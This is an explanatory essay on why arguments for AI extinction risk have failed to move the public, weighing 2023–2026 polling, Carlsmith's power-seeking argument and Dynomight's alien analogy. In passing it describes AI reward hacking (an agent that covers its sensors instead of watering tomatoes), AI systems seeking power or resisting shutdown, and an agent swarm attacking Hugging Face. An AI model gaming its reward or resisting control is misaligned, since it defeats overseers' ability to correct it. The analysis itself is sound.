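# Why abstract arguments for AI danger have not moved the public, and whether engagement is only a matter of time

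## The claim that the public is unmoved, and what would count as moving it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others set out the main argument for it around 2010, and some of the field's best-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have since said they share the worry. People who find the argument convincing have long been troubled that most others do not respond to it. One explanation is that the public has not paid attention yet and will be persuaded when it does.

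Seth Herd, who spent more than twenty years researching cognitive psychology and neuroscience and now works on AI alignment (how to give AI systems goals that match people's), put that explanation in compact form in November 2025. In an essay that mostly imagines the public's reaction to blundering AI agents, Herd remarked that many in AI safety are dismayed to find people "largely unmoved by abstract arguments for the dangers of AI". Herd's diagnosis takes only a few sentences, but there are five separate claims in it:

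1. The public is unmoved.
2. Most people have not become interested enough yet.
3. Those who have engaged mostly work on AI or stand to gain from it, and this biases them towards dismissing the danger.
4. Nontechnical people usually do understand why it is dangerous to create something more capable than you that may not share your interests.
5. Public opinion will shift, perhaps dramatically and fast, as AI takes jobs and comes to seem more human or more alien.

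By autumn 2026, the claim that the public is unmoved was doubtful, because most Americans were telling pollsters that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Herd rightly treats the forecast of a shift as a guess, and leaves open whether the shift would reach AI's supporters or only make them stop listening.

Taken together, the claims are hard to refute. They imply that a hairdresser who is unconcerned about the danger has not engaged yet, and that a machine-learning engineer who has read the literature and is still unconcerned has a stake. If every case is explained in one of these two ways, no one's lack of concern can count as evidence that the argument is weak, or that a person can understand it and still not care very much. Both explanations might be true, but to test them, researchers have to measure attention and self-interest separately from opinion, and then see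 whether attentive people with nothing to gain worry more.

Herd's own experience includes a case that fits neither rule well. In *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an earlier essay written after the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat made headlines, Herd reported being amazed at how easily laypeople accepted that self-aware, goal-driven AI is a danger, and equally amazed at how hard it was to convince experts in machine learning and cognitive science. Herd suspected the experts of defending their field, or a comfortable view of the world. Yet when Herd talked it through calmly with a close friend who had worked at the AI company DeepMind, their disagreement turned out to be about timing. The friend expected dangerous AI in about thirty years, or perhaps never, and thought the problem could wait. Self-interest may make a long forecast attractive, but someone who sincerely expects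 dangerous AI to be decades away can be calm about it without being biased.

Herd bases the claim that nontechnical people see the danger on personal observation and on Connor Leahy, who at the time ran the AI company Conjecture and campaigned with ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. In a podcast interview, The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025), Leahy says that if you tell people some guys in San Francisco are building things smarter than humans that they don't really know how to control, and ask how they feel about it, "the answer is universally bad." He says people want to know how this can be legal.

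That claim is weaker than the conclusion Herd draws from it. Leahy's question already contains every premise: machines smarter than us are coming, and their makers cannot control them. A listener can dislike that prospect without understanding why it might be true, or believing it after the conversation. "Universally" is also a campaigner's word. Leahy mentions polls in Britain and the United States here but gives no figures from them.

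### The simple argument and the technical argument

Herd's complaint concerns "abstract arguments", while Herd's optimism rests on a much plainer one, so it matters which of them people have heard.

The simple argument is just that it is dangerous to create something more capable than you that may not share your interests. People usually support it by pointing to other animals. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees because we are smarter, not stronger. AI Impacts, a research group that has catalogued arguments for AI risk, lists this as the "second species" argument: humans dominate other animals through superior thinking and coordination, AI will in effect be a species with abilities superior to ours, and so AI will dominate us. *So where's this AI thing going*, an essay for general readers from autumn 2026, compares the situation to news that aliens will land in a few years, except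 that we are building and training these aliens ourselves.

The simple argument is easy to follow but also easy to dispute. AI Impacts records the objections that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles without having obviously dominated them, and that powerful countries today do not generally wipe out weak ones. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the chimpanzee comparison suggestive but "far from airtight", mainly because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. When Leahy told the interviewer Nate Hagens that things do not end well for you when something is smarter than you and you don't control it, Hagens replied within seconds that this holds unless it is wiser and kinder than he is. Leahy granted the point and asked whether Hagens knew how to make computers wise, adding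 that nobody does. Nobody can settle that question without looking at how developers train AI systems and what goals the systems end up with, which the simple argument does not cover.

Carlsmith's version of the technical argument for AI danger has six premises. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power would do for them. People will have strong incentives to build such systems. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy. Some deployed systems will seek power and do enormous damage. The problem will grow until humanity has permanently lost control. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

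Much of this depends on the *goal-directed agent*, which Carlsmith defines as a system that uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. MuZero, a program that learns how a game works and uses what it has learned to plan its moves, qualifies, but a thermostat does not. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that the AI systems of the day either did not plan in this sense or had no grasp of their wider situation, so the dangerous kind was still a forecast. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had a glossary entry for AI agents that make plans, act on the web and delegate tasks to other agents with little or no human oversight, and its companion report on risk management identified them as a rapidly growing source of risk. A listener in 2026 therefore has to take far less of this premise on trust.

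An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its makers or users did not want; *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also counts goals that conflict with the intentions of society more broadly. Misalignment can be trivial, as in the example in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) of a system that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea. It can also be unintended, because developers often reward a system in training for something measurable that stands in for what they want. Thorstad cites an agent that was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them.

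*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals. Money, computing power and not being switched off would help a system whether its goal was to cure cancer or to corner the copper market. A misaligned system could therefore come into conflict with people without any malice, because controlling them would help it achieve its goal.

A listener can understand an argument like this one, find each step likely, and still think the catastrophe unlikely. Someone who gives each of the six premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets about 26 per cent for the conclusion (0.8 to the sixth power). Carlsmith's own estimate was roughly 5 per cent in 2021 and more than 10 per cent a year later.

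Philosophers dispute the role of instrumental convergence in particular. Thorstad agrees that power would serve many goals but denies that agents with those goals will therefore seize it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. For the argument to work, AI systems would have to care so little about anything else that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve their goals, and Thorstad does not think the leading arguments establish this. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds an element of truth in the thesis but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction unless we already know something about an agent's final goals, although it is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute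 power. Herd's diagnosis does not obviously account for a sceptic like Thorstad, who has clearly paid attention and whose objection does not depend on the price of AI shares.

### From hearing about it to doing something

People can be "unmoved" by AI danger in several ways. They may never have heard of it, or they may have heard of it and not believe it. They may believe it but not be concerned, where concern means how worried they say they are when a pollster asks. They may be concerned but rank a dozen other problems higher (this ranking is called salience). Or they may rank it near the top and still take no action, such as voting, petitioning or protesting. People's concern may not match how likely they think the danger is. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe (their "p(doom)", in the field's slang) at 2 per cent may worry more than someone who puts it at 20 per cent.

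Suppose a pollster calls Denise, a receptionist at a dental practice in Ohio who has heard a podcast about AI getting out of human control. When the pollster asks whether that could really happen, she says it probably could. She also says she is very concerned, and she means it. Then the pollster asks her to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list, and Denise says grocery prices and, after some thought, health insurance. In November she votes for the candidate she would have voted for anyway, whose views on AI she could not describe. A newspaper reporting the answers on concern would count Denise among the alarmed, even though her concern about AI did not affect her vote.

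Real people report the same gap. In the 2026 forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a long-time reader of AI safety writing recalls being intellectually convinced in 2022 by the abstract arguments in Eliezer Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities", a bleak catalogue of reasons to expect disaster. The reader thought that maybe they should do something, but didn't do that much. The danger did not feel real to them until a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026. More than an hour into the conversation with Leahy, Hagens reported honestly wanting to buy a puppy after hearing all this, because a puppy is AI-proof.

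Health researchers have a finer scale for how people go from not knowing about a hazard to acting on it, the Precaution Adoption Process Model. *Wearable device-based interventions in heat-exposed outdoor workers* lists its seven stages: unaware of the hazard, unengaged, undecided about acting, decided against acting, decided in favour, acting, and keeping the precaution up over time. The public Herd describes would be at the "unengaged" stage. *Pregnant Women's Intentions to Implement Safety Practices for Preventing Infant Injury* applies that label to mothers who know about a risk but have not considered acting on it.

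Herd's account leaves out the people who have considered acting and decided against it. They look like the unengaged because neither group acts. More attention might well change what the unengaged do, but it has already failed to change the behaviour of those who decided against acting. Denise could belong to either group. On this model, people at different stages also need different information to move on, so an argument that takes someone from ignorance to worry may not help get them to write a letter or vote.

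The model fits AI imperfectly, because a mother can put up a stair gate herself, while Denise can take no precaution of her own against a misaligned AI system. She has only a very small share in what her government does. Hagens also raised this with Leahy, saying that such stories leave people with an ill feeling and a sense that they can do nothing. Leahy first suggested sending a letter to one's representative, which ControlAI's website largely fills in.

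No single kind of evidence covers every step from hearing about the danger to acting on it. Polls with fixed questions can show how many people have heard of the danger, believe in it and say it concerns them, though a fixed question also prompts respondents to think about the danger, much as Leahy's does. To measure salience, pollsters have to make people choose between issues or let them name one unprompted. Votes, petitions, protests and letters to legislators show whether people act. Experiments in which researchers give an argument to some participants and not to others can test whether arguments change belief or concern, and whether the simple argument does better than the technical one, but they reveal little about votes unless someone goes back to the participants months later. Surveys of AI researchers, compared with surveys of people with no stake in the industry, can help assess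 Herd's charge of bias. Testing the forecast of a rapid shift requires asking the same questions before and after a well-publicised AI failure, and again once news coverage has faded.

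## What polls have shown since 2023

Few pollsters have asked the public the same question about AI year after year. Our World in Data, a research publication based in Oxford, points out that most surveys give only a snapshot. But the polling company YouGov has been asking Americans the same question about the danger of extinction since 2023.

### The same question, asked again

The first poll came in April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing certain large AI systems. YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Forty-six per cent said they were concerned, 19 per cent very and 27 per cent somewhat.

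That number drew some criticism, partly because an earlier question in the same poll had quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov ran a more careful poll of 1,000 adult citizens that month, moving the question about a pause later in the poll. It first asked how likely people thought it was that humanity would end from any cause. AI was one of nine possible causes listed, and people could say it was impossible for AI to end humanity. In this poll, 18 per cent were very concerned and 28 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent again.

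YouGov has since repeated the question several times. The table shows YouGov's results beside a longer series from the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited (%) | Pew: more excited than concerned (%) | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (%) |
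|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 18 | |
| 2022 | 38 | 15 | |
| 2023 | 52 | 10 | 46 (April), 43 (November) |
| 2024 | 51 | 11 | 36 (December) |
| 2025 | 50 | 10 | 37 (March), 43 (June) |
| 2026 | 52 | 9 | 45 (April) |

The figures in the right-hand column do not reflect how much AI improved over those three years. Concern about extinction was lowest at the end of 2024, in a poll of 1,110 adults reported by MarketingProfs, a trade publication. It was higher again in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and the following spring (YouGov, 2026). The smaller polls have a margin of error of about four points. The dip is too large to be noise, but the difference between 46 per cent in April 2023 and 45 per cent in April 2026 is within the margin of error.

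Any explanation for the dip in concern is a guess. There were many public warnings in the spring of 2023, and people may have stopped thinking about them. If so, the dip is a small example of concern fading as news coverage declines.

When YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 adults in November 2023, 23 per cent were not concerned at all and 11 per cent were unsure. By April 2026, those shares were 16 and 18 per cent, while the share who were concerned had risen by just two points. Some people seem to have gone from dismissing the danger to not knowing what to think of it, a shift that the percentage "concerned" doesn't show.

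Pew's question is about daily life and does not mention extinction, but Pew has asked it for longer and recruits its panel at random. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest results, from 3,488 adults interviewed on 22–28 June 2026. Almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, and the national figure has since stayed between 50 and 52 per cent.

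The overall share has stayed steady, but two age groups have moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 to 47 per cent. Had older people's views not changed, the overall share would have risen.

Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University found a dip like YouGov's (Gallup, 2026). The share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Young adults' views worsened the most. On a related YouGov question, the share expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, and was 46 per cent in April 2026.

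In November 2025, when Herd described people as largely unmoved, YouGov's most recent published figure showed that more than four in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. About as many had said so two and a half years earlier. Herd could fairly have said that three years of argument and rapid progress in AI had produced no lasting increase in concern.

### The polls of autumn 2026

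Pollsters ran a burst of surveys in September 2026 in response to a burst of warnings about AI that month. An Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Within days, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down.

The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September, asking how great a risk there was that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent called the risk almost certain, 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate. News reports rounded the 63 per cent total up to "about two-thirds". Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 per cent saw a very small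 risk or none. "Terrified" is a strong word for this result, because only 37 per cent rated the risk above moderate.

A few days later, CBS News reported in *Will AI harm humans?* that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that the public wants to slow development but not stop it.

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38 per cent of respondents said they were very concerned, 35 per cent somewhat concerned, 14 per cent not so concerned and 11 per cent not concerned at all. Eighty-six per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9 per cent opposed it. Respondents were more worried about people using AI to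 do harm than about AI agents acting on their own.

In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow, as the AP reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workers.

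Any one of these polls might mislead, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that ask about AI in different ways. Roser used only surveys that chose people at random. Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers, and the other four pollsters used panels recruited at random, mostly by post. One of the five, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next decade.

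| Pollster | Interviews in 2026 | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 1,397 adults, 19–23 March | 55% more harm than good | 34% more good than harm |
| Gallup | 3,270 adults, 4–11 May | 39% more harm than good | 9% more good than harm |
| Pew | 3,488 adults, 22–28 June | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults, 16 June–19 July | 42% negative effect | 17% positive effect |
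| Ipsos | 2,545 adults, 9–13 October | 17% "extremely bad" for society | 2% "extremely good" for society |

In all five surveys, more people are negative about AI than positive. The size of the positive minority depends heavily on whether the survey offers a middle answer. Pew and Gallup offer one, and 37 per cent of Pew's respondents chose it, while only 9 per cent gave a positive answer. Quinnipiac made people choose between harm and good, and 34 per cent chose good.

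### Why one poll finds 27 per cent and another 73

The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27 per cent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Less than four months later, 73 per cent of adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned about a threat to human survival. Both results are real, and campaigners will quote Quinnipiac's while sceptics quote *The Argument*'s.

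Denise, the dental receptionist from Ohio, shows how both might be true. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that AI wipes out humanity. She would say no if asked whether extinction is likely, but "somewhat" if asked whether she is concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival, because a one-in-twenty chance of everyone dying is terrible. If Public First had called, she might have answered "moderate". Newspapers could count her as alarmed or as unconvinced depending on which answer they reported, even though her opinion hadn't changed.

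Much of this is due to the verb. A respondent can agree that almost anything "could potentially threaten" us without expecting it to happen. YouGov's question is about the possibility that AI *will* cause the end of the human race, which is a narrower and more drastic outcome than a threat to survival. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Some people will take it to mean how worried they are, given how likely they think extinction is, while others will take it to mean how bad extinction would be. Since nobody wants extinction, the second group will say they are concerned however unlikely they think it is.

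Polls do not always find more people concerned about a threat than people who think it likely. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 46 per cent were concerned about AI ending humanity and 44 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely to do so. For an act of God, 62 per cent thought it likely and only 42 per cent were concerned, presumably because many believers expect God to end the world and are at peace with the idea.

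That 44 per cent is also well above *The Argument*'s 27 per cent, although both polls asked about likelihood. YouGov polled three years earlier, counted everyone who answered "somewhat likely" or higher, and put AI in a list of catastrophes that included nuclear war. Nothing in the repeated questions suggests that belief in the danger collapsed between the two polls, as the figures would imply if read as a trend.

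Another part of the gap comes from respondents who are unsure. Eileen Yam, who designs surveys on AI at Pew, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that as many as a fifth of respondents or slightly more will answer "not sure" to some AI questions if the pollster offers that option. YouGov offers it, and 18 per cent chose it in April 2026. Quinnipiac's published answers leave only 2 per cent unaccounted for. Dropping the undecided from both polls raises YouGov's 45 per cent to 54 and Quinnipiac's 73 to 74, which shrinks the gap between them from 28 points to 20.

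Some of the remaining 20 points could be a real change, because Quinnipiac interviewed people five months later, after a summer of incidents. But timing cannot explain the whole gap, because YouGov was still getting much lower figures with its own question in September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned that month, up from 42 per cent in 2023, along with 44 per cent of conservatives. Both figures are well below Quinnipiac's for the whole country. Quinnipiac's wording probably accounts for much of what timing does not explain.

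#### What people worry about before anyone mentions extinction

Naming a danger makes people more concerned about it. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 43 per cent were concerned that the human race might end, before they were asked about any particular cause. Later in the same interview, 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried about one way for humanity to end should be worried about humanity ending, but they are understandable because a mushroom cloud is easier to picture than "the end of the human race".

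Naming AI in the question seems to have little effect on concern. In March 2026 YouGov asked about the possibility that *a technology*, which it did not name, would end the human race, and 41 per cent were concerned. A few weeks later, 45 per cent were concerned that AI would do so.

AI came fifth of the nine causes on YouGov's 2023 list, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. A quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. "Somewhat concerned" can therefore mean very mild worry, so the share who say "very concerned" is a better measure of serious worry.

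By that measure, extinction is one of people's smaller fears about AI. When YouGov asked in April 2026 about 15 other possible results of AI, 63 per cent were very concerned about deepfakes, 54 per cent about privacy and 45 per cent about the replacement of human jobs. The lowest figure among the 15 was 37 per cent, for the reinforcement of social biases, compared with 18 per cent for the end of the human race.

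An AP interview gives a similar picture. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his top concern about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagines a train of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He did bring up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it, then added that there isn't really anything he can do. He could easily join the 73 per cent in a fixed-question poll, but if asked an open question, he would talk about trucks.

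#### What wording does to support for a pause

In 2023, YouGov tested how wording affected support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development by randomly giving each respondent one of three versions of the question. Support was 57 per cent when the question included no arguments, 61 per cent when it quoted the technology leaders' fears, and 60 per cent when it also gave the critics' reply. The arguments made little difference, and with roughly 330 people answering each version, differences that small could be chance.

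The choice of answers offered seems to matter more. In *Politico*'s September 2026 poll, which asked about pausing or continuing, people preferred a pause by 48 per cent to 31. Later that month, Quinnipiac gave people four options on pace. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Apparently, many people who would choose a pause over continuing at full speed prefer a milder option when one is available, which also fits what CBS News found. A campaigner for a pause can truthfully say that more Americans favour one than oppose it, but should not assume that all of those people would reject a compromise.

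#### Who answers

YouGov polls a panel that people sign up for, and Roser left all such opt-in polls out of the comparison. To show how they can go wrong, Roser cites one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed. Some people answer online surveys carelessly or for fun, which inflates the count for any extreme answer that few people sincerely hold.

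This weakness casts more doubt on YouGov's exact levels than on its trend, since it was present in every poll. It also calls for caution about the 17 per cent who told Public First, in an online poll, that the destruction of humanity was almost certain. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent does not have this problem, because Quinnipiac called random phone numbers, but there are doubts about the question it asked.

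### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports on a Gallup study of 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that the worry is concentrated in wealthy countries where many people use AI every day, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, by the polling company Ipsos, also places Americans near the top for pessimism. Most Americans call AI's effect on society today mixed, but 35 per cent call it negative and only 10 per cent positive.

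British opinion looks more like American opinion. *What does the public think about AI?*, a 2025 review of the research, concluded that both publics may be more concerned than optimistic, though the evidence was mixed and might not generalise to other parts of the world. In September 2026, after the same warnings that American pollsters were asking about, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* recorded growing worry in Britain too.

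The Gallup and Ipsos results are about AI in general, so people in a country could like today's chatbots and still fear later systems. Even so, the results make it harder to treat "the public" as a single group that has or has not started to take AI danger seriously. Herd's complaint and most of the evidence against it concern English-speaking countries, where people already tended to be pessimistic about AI.

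### Which steps had moved, and when

By 2023 most Americans had heard about the danger from AI, the first step towards acting on it, at least in the loose sense of knowing what the question was about. In November of that year nearly nine in ten gave a definite answer when YouGov asked about AI ending the human race. Familiarity with AI has grown since. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, found that 59 per cent said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50 per cent in late 2024.

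The Rutgers researchers tested people's understanding of AI by asking which of 12 statements about it were accurate. The average score was 48 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Daily users were far more confident than other people but scored 49 per cent. This is some of the better evidence for Herd's view that most people have not yet engaged, because a person can use AI every day without learning how it works.

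Belief is the hardest step to put a date on. A large minority had already taken it by April 2023, when 44 per cent thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Later polls asked about likelihood or risk in different words, so their figures of 27 per cent in June 2026 and 63 per cent in September cannot show whether belief rose or fell.

The evidence on concern is much better. Concern was already high when YouGov first asked its question in April 2023, so YouGov's polls don't show the initial rise, but a 14-point jump in Pew's polls between 2022 and 2023 suggests that it was recent. Concern then fell, and in spring 2026 it was back at its April 2023 level. By September it had risen further among liberals. The title of YouGov's report on a poll taken for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), describes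 the general direction. The rise above the 2023 level is the only change in these polls that is unique to 2026, and it did not happen among conservatives.

By the summer of 2026, few voters had begun to rank the danger highly. In *The Argument*'s June poll, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. These voters had heard the argument and accepted its most extreme conclusion, but they still cared more about other issues.

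## Why the danger of a more capable agent is easy to grasp

The voters who think extinction is likely but care more about other issues have presumably understood the argument, even though they don't act on it. Herd thinks that nontechnical people usually understand it, even if they don't know how a neural network works. But the people who say this about the public are mostly trying to raise alarm about AI, and they may overestimate how much of the argument their listeners accept.

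### Thirty aliens with an IQ of 300

The best-known recent version of the simple argument is "Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments", which the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight published in October 2025. Dynomight was tired of explanations full of phrases like "dangerous convergent subgoals" and "decisive strategic advantage", and used a scenario about a spaceship instead. Readers criticized the scenario on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, in a thread that the website frontpage reproduces.

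Dynomight asks readers to imagine that thirty aliens are coming to Earth. They have no technology that we lack, they breed at about the same rate as humans, and no other ships are following them. But each has an IQ of 300. Dynomight expects most people to find this worrying, and adds that an AI with an IQ of 300 might really arrive in the next few decades.

The argument has three premises:

1. An AI far more intelligent than any human could plausibly appear within decades.
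2. It would have a person's other abilities too, so it would want things and make long-term plans.
3. Nobody can be sure that sharing the planet with such a being would go well.

Dynomight concludes only that some worry is reasonable.

Listeners can understand the third premise from ordinary life. Suppose a chain of clinics buys the dental practice where Denise works. The new regional manager knows far more about the business than she does, has better lawyers, and wants the practice to cost less. Denise can see that this might go badly for her even if the manager has nothing against her. She would still worry if she couldn't tell a friend exactly how the manager could hurt her, since she doesn't know, as the manager does, which of her duties a call centre could take over.

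Ordinary life gives people little reason to believe the first premise, and Dynomight thinks most of the disagreement is about that premise. Dynomight conjectures that people who truly accept that such an AI may appear are almost always at least somewhat worried. The first commenter in the thread, who dismisses current AI as "a fancy guessing algorithm", fits this conjecture. But the word "truly" makes it about as hard to refute as Herd's diagnosis. If someone claims to accept the premise and isn't worried, Dynomight can reply that they haven't truly accepted it.

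Some readers stayed fairly calm about the aliens. One pointed out that there were only thirty of them, with no reinforcements and no better technology. This reader saw "some potential concerns" but nothing that would end civilisation, and thought AI was riskier. Another replied with a scenario set ten years later, in which the aliens run the computer maker Dell, design their own chips and are easily beating their competitors on price. A third reader, on the forum Lemmy, thought things would probably be fine for about two hundred years.

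The first of these readers had noticed that software can be copied, so an AI might not stay at thirty individuals for long. Dynomight left this out on purpose. When a reader on Lemmy suggested a more alarming version, Dynomight worried that it would increase the "surface area of disagreement", since someone might answer that AI will need too much computing power to multiply quickly. Dynomight wanted the scenario with the fewest assumptions, even if it was not the most likely one.

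The argument also leaves out the size of the risk and what to do about it. One Lemmy reader objected that anything has a non-zero risk of happening, and that what matters is how large this risk is, over what period, and what it would cost to reduce. Dynomight agreed that using the argument to support a policy requires comparing risks and rewards. Dynomight thinks the risk is large enough to justify spending a lot on it, but concedes that this "definitely is not implied by the minimal argument". So people can follow the thought experiment, agree with it, and still have no view on whether governments should ban anything.

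An IQ of 300 can't be taken literally, because IQ scores rank people against one another. One commenter pointed out that the scale currently stops at about 196, which is roughly where the highest scorer among eight billion people would be if the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. The phrase "much smarter than the smartest human" would make the same point, although it is less memorable.

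### Why the idea might come naturally

Herd offers two explanations for why people grasp the danger so readily. One is that their ancestors "avoided being wiped out by misaligned humans", so they descend from people who were good at noticing when others had different plans.

This is probably partly true, but it isn't enough to support Herd's conclusion. Our ancestors also survived by trading with strangers and forming alliances with people whose interests only partly matched their own, so their history prepared us to trust as well as to be suspicious. Their rivals were also about as clever as they were, so they never had to deal with a neighbour as far above them in intelligence as they were above chimpanzees.

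Herd's other explanation is that people instinctively detect agents, meaning things that act on purpose, even where there are none. Evolution would have favoured people who too often mistook the wind for a predator, because that mistake causes only a moment's fright, while failing to notice a real predator could be fatal.

People see agents where there are none. In a 1944 experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short silent film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a box. Nearly all the viewers described characters with intentions, who chased one another and fought.

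The evolutionary explanation has weaker support. If it were right, people should detect agents more readily when they are frightened. The psychologists David Maij, Hein van Schie and Michiel van Elk tested this in six small experiments published in 2019, using threatening pictures, horror music and virtual reality. The threats did not make participants more likely to perceive agents or intentions that weren't there. These were mild threats in a laboratory, so the explanation might still be right, but it remains a conjecture.

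What makes people treat something as an entity rather than a tool matters more for AI. In a 2007 theory of anthropomorphism, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people are more likely to see a mind in something if it resembles a human, if they need to explain or predict its behaviour, and if they are lonely. Chatbots fit all three conditions, since they talk fluently, behave unpredictably and are available to lonely people at any hour. Herd similarly expects narrow, specialised systems to cause little alarm and agents that work without supervision to cause a lot.

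But people can see an AI as an entity without seeing it as a threat. When OpenAI shut down GPT-4o, which many users had grown fond of, they complained until the company brought it back. One Hacker News commenter took this as a sign of how much influence an AI could gain without even trying. Another replied that players had also persuaded Blizzard to bring back an old version of *World of Warcraft*, which nobody considers superintelligent. Whatever the episode shows about AI's power, those users did not react as if they had met a predator. The instinct to see a mind in a chatbot might lead some people to fear it and others to confide in it.

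People who see intentions in triangles will also see them in AI, whether or not there are any. If this instinct for detecting agency explains why the argument feels obvious, then the feeling is poor evidence that the argument is right, though it isn't evidence against it either.

### What listeners take from it

Another advocate's recollections support the argument less than Leahy's anecdotes do. In a forum discussion of the best intuition pumps for AI safety, mariushobbhahn (2021) reported that newcomers usually respond in one of three ways. Some say it makes a lot of sense and ask what they can do. Some understand it rationally but don't feel it. The rest are not convinced, because they think machines can't be smarter than humans or that we can just program them the way we want. mariushobbhahn usually heard these objections even after explaining why an off switch might not work and why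 intelligence does not imply morality.

These are also anecdotes, and they date from before ChatGPT, when it took more imagination to picture a very capable machine. But the second group is a problem for Herd's optimism, because these people have understood the argument without being moved by it.

The alien story doesn't answer the third group's objection. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was playing the sceptic in that discussion, asked why an AI should be as hard to control as a human, when its behaviour depends on source code that we control. Nobody would assume that Google Maps is as hard to control as a person. The reply is that developers train an AI model and then find out what it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. This is easy to say, but listeners won't know it from their experience of difficult people, because it is a fact about machine learning.

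Another commenter suggested that listeners may have good reason to resist an argument they can't answer. When young, the commenter met a Christian fanatic who kept producing new proofs that the Bible must be true. The commenter couldn't spot the errors right away but was confident there were some, and described resisting persuasive salespeople in the same way. A listener who says "I suppose so" to Dynomight's argument about aliens may also doubt it without being able to say what's wrong with it, in which case a campaigner can easily mistake politeness for agreement.

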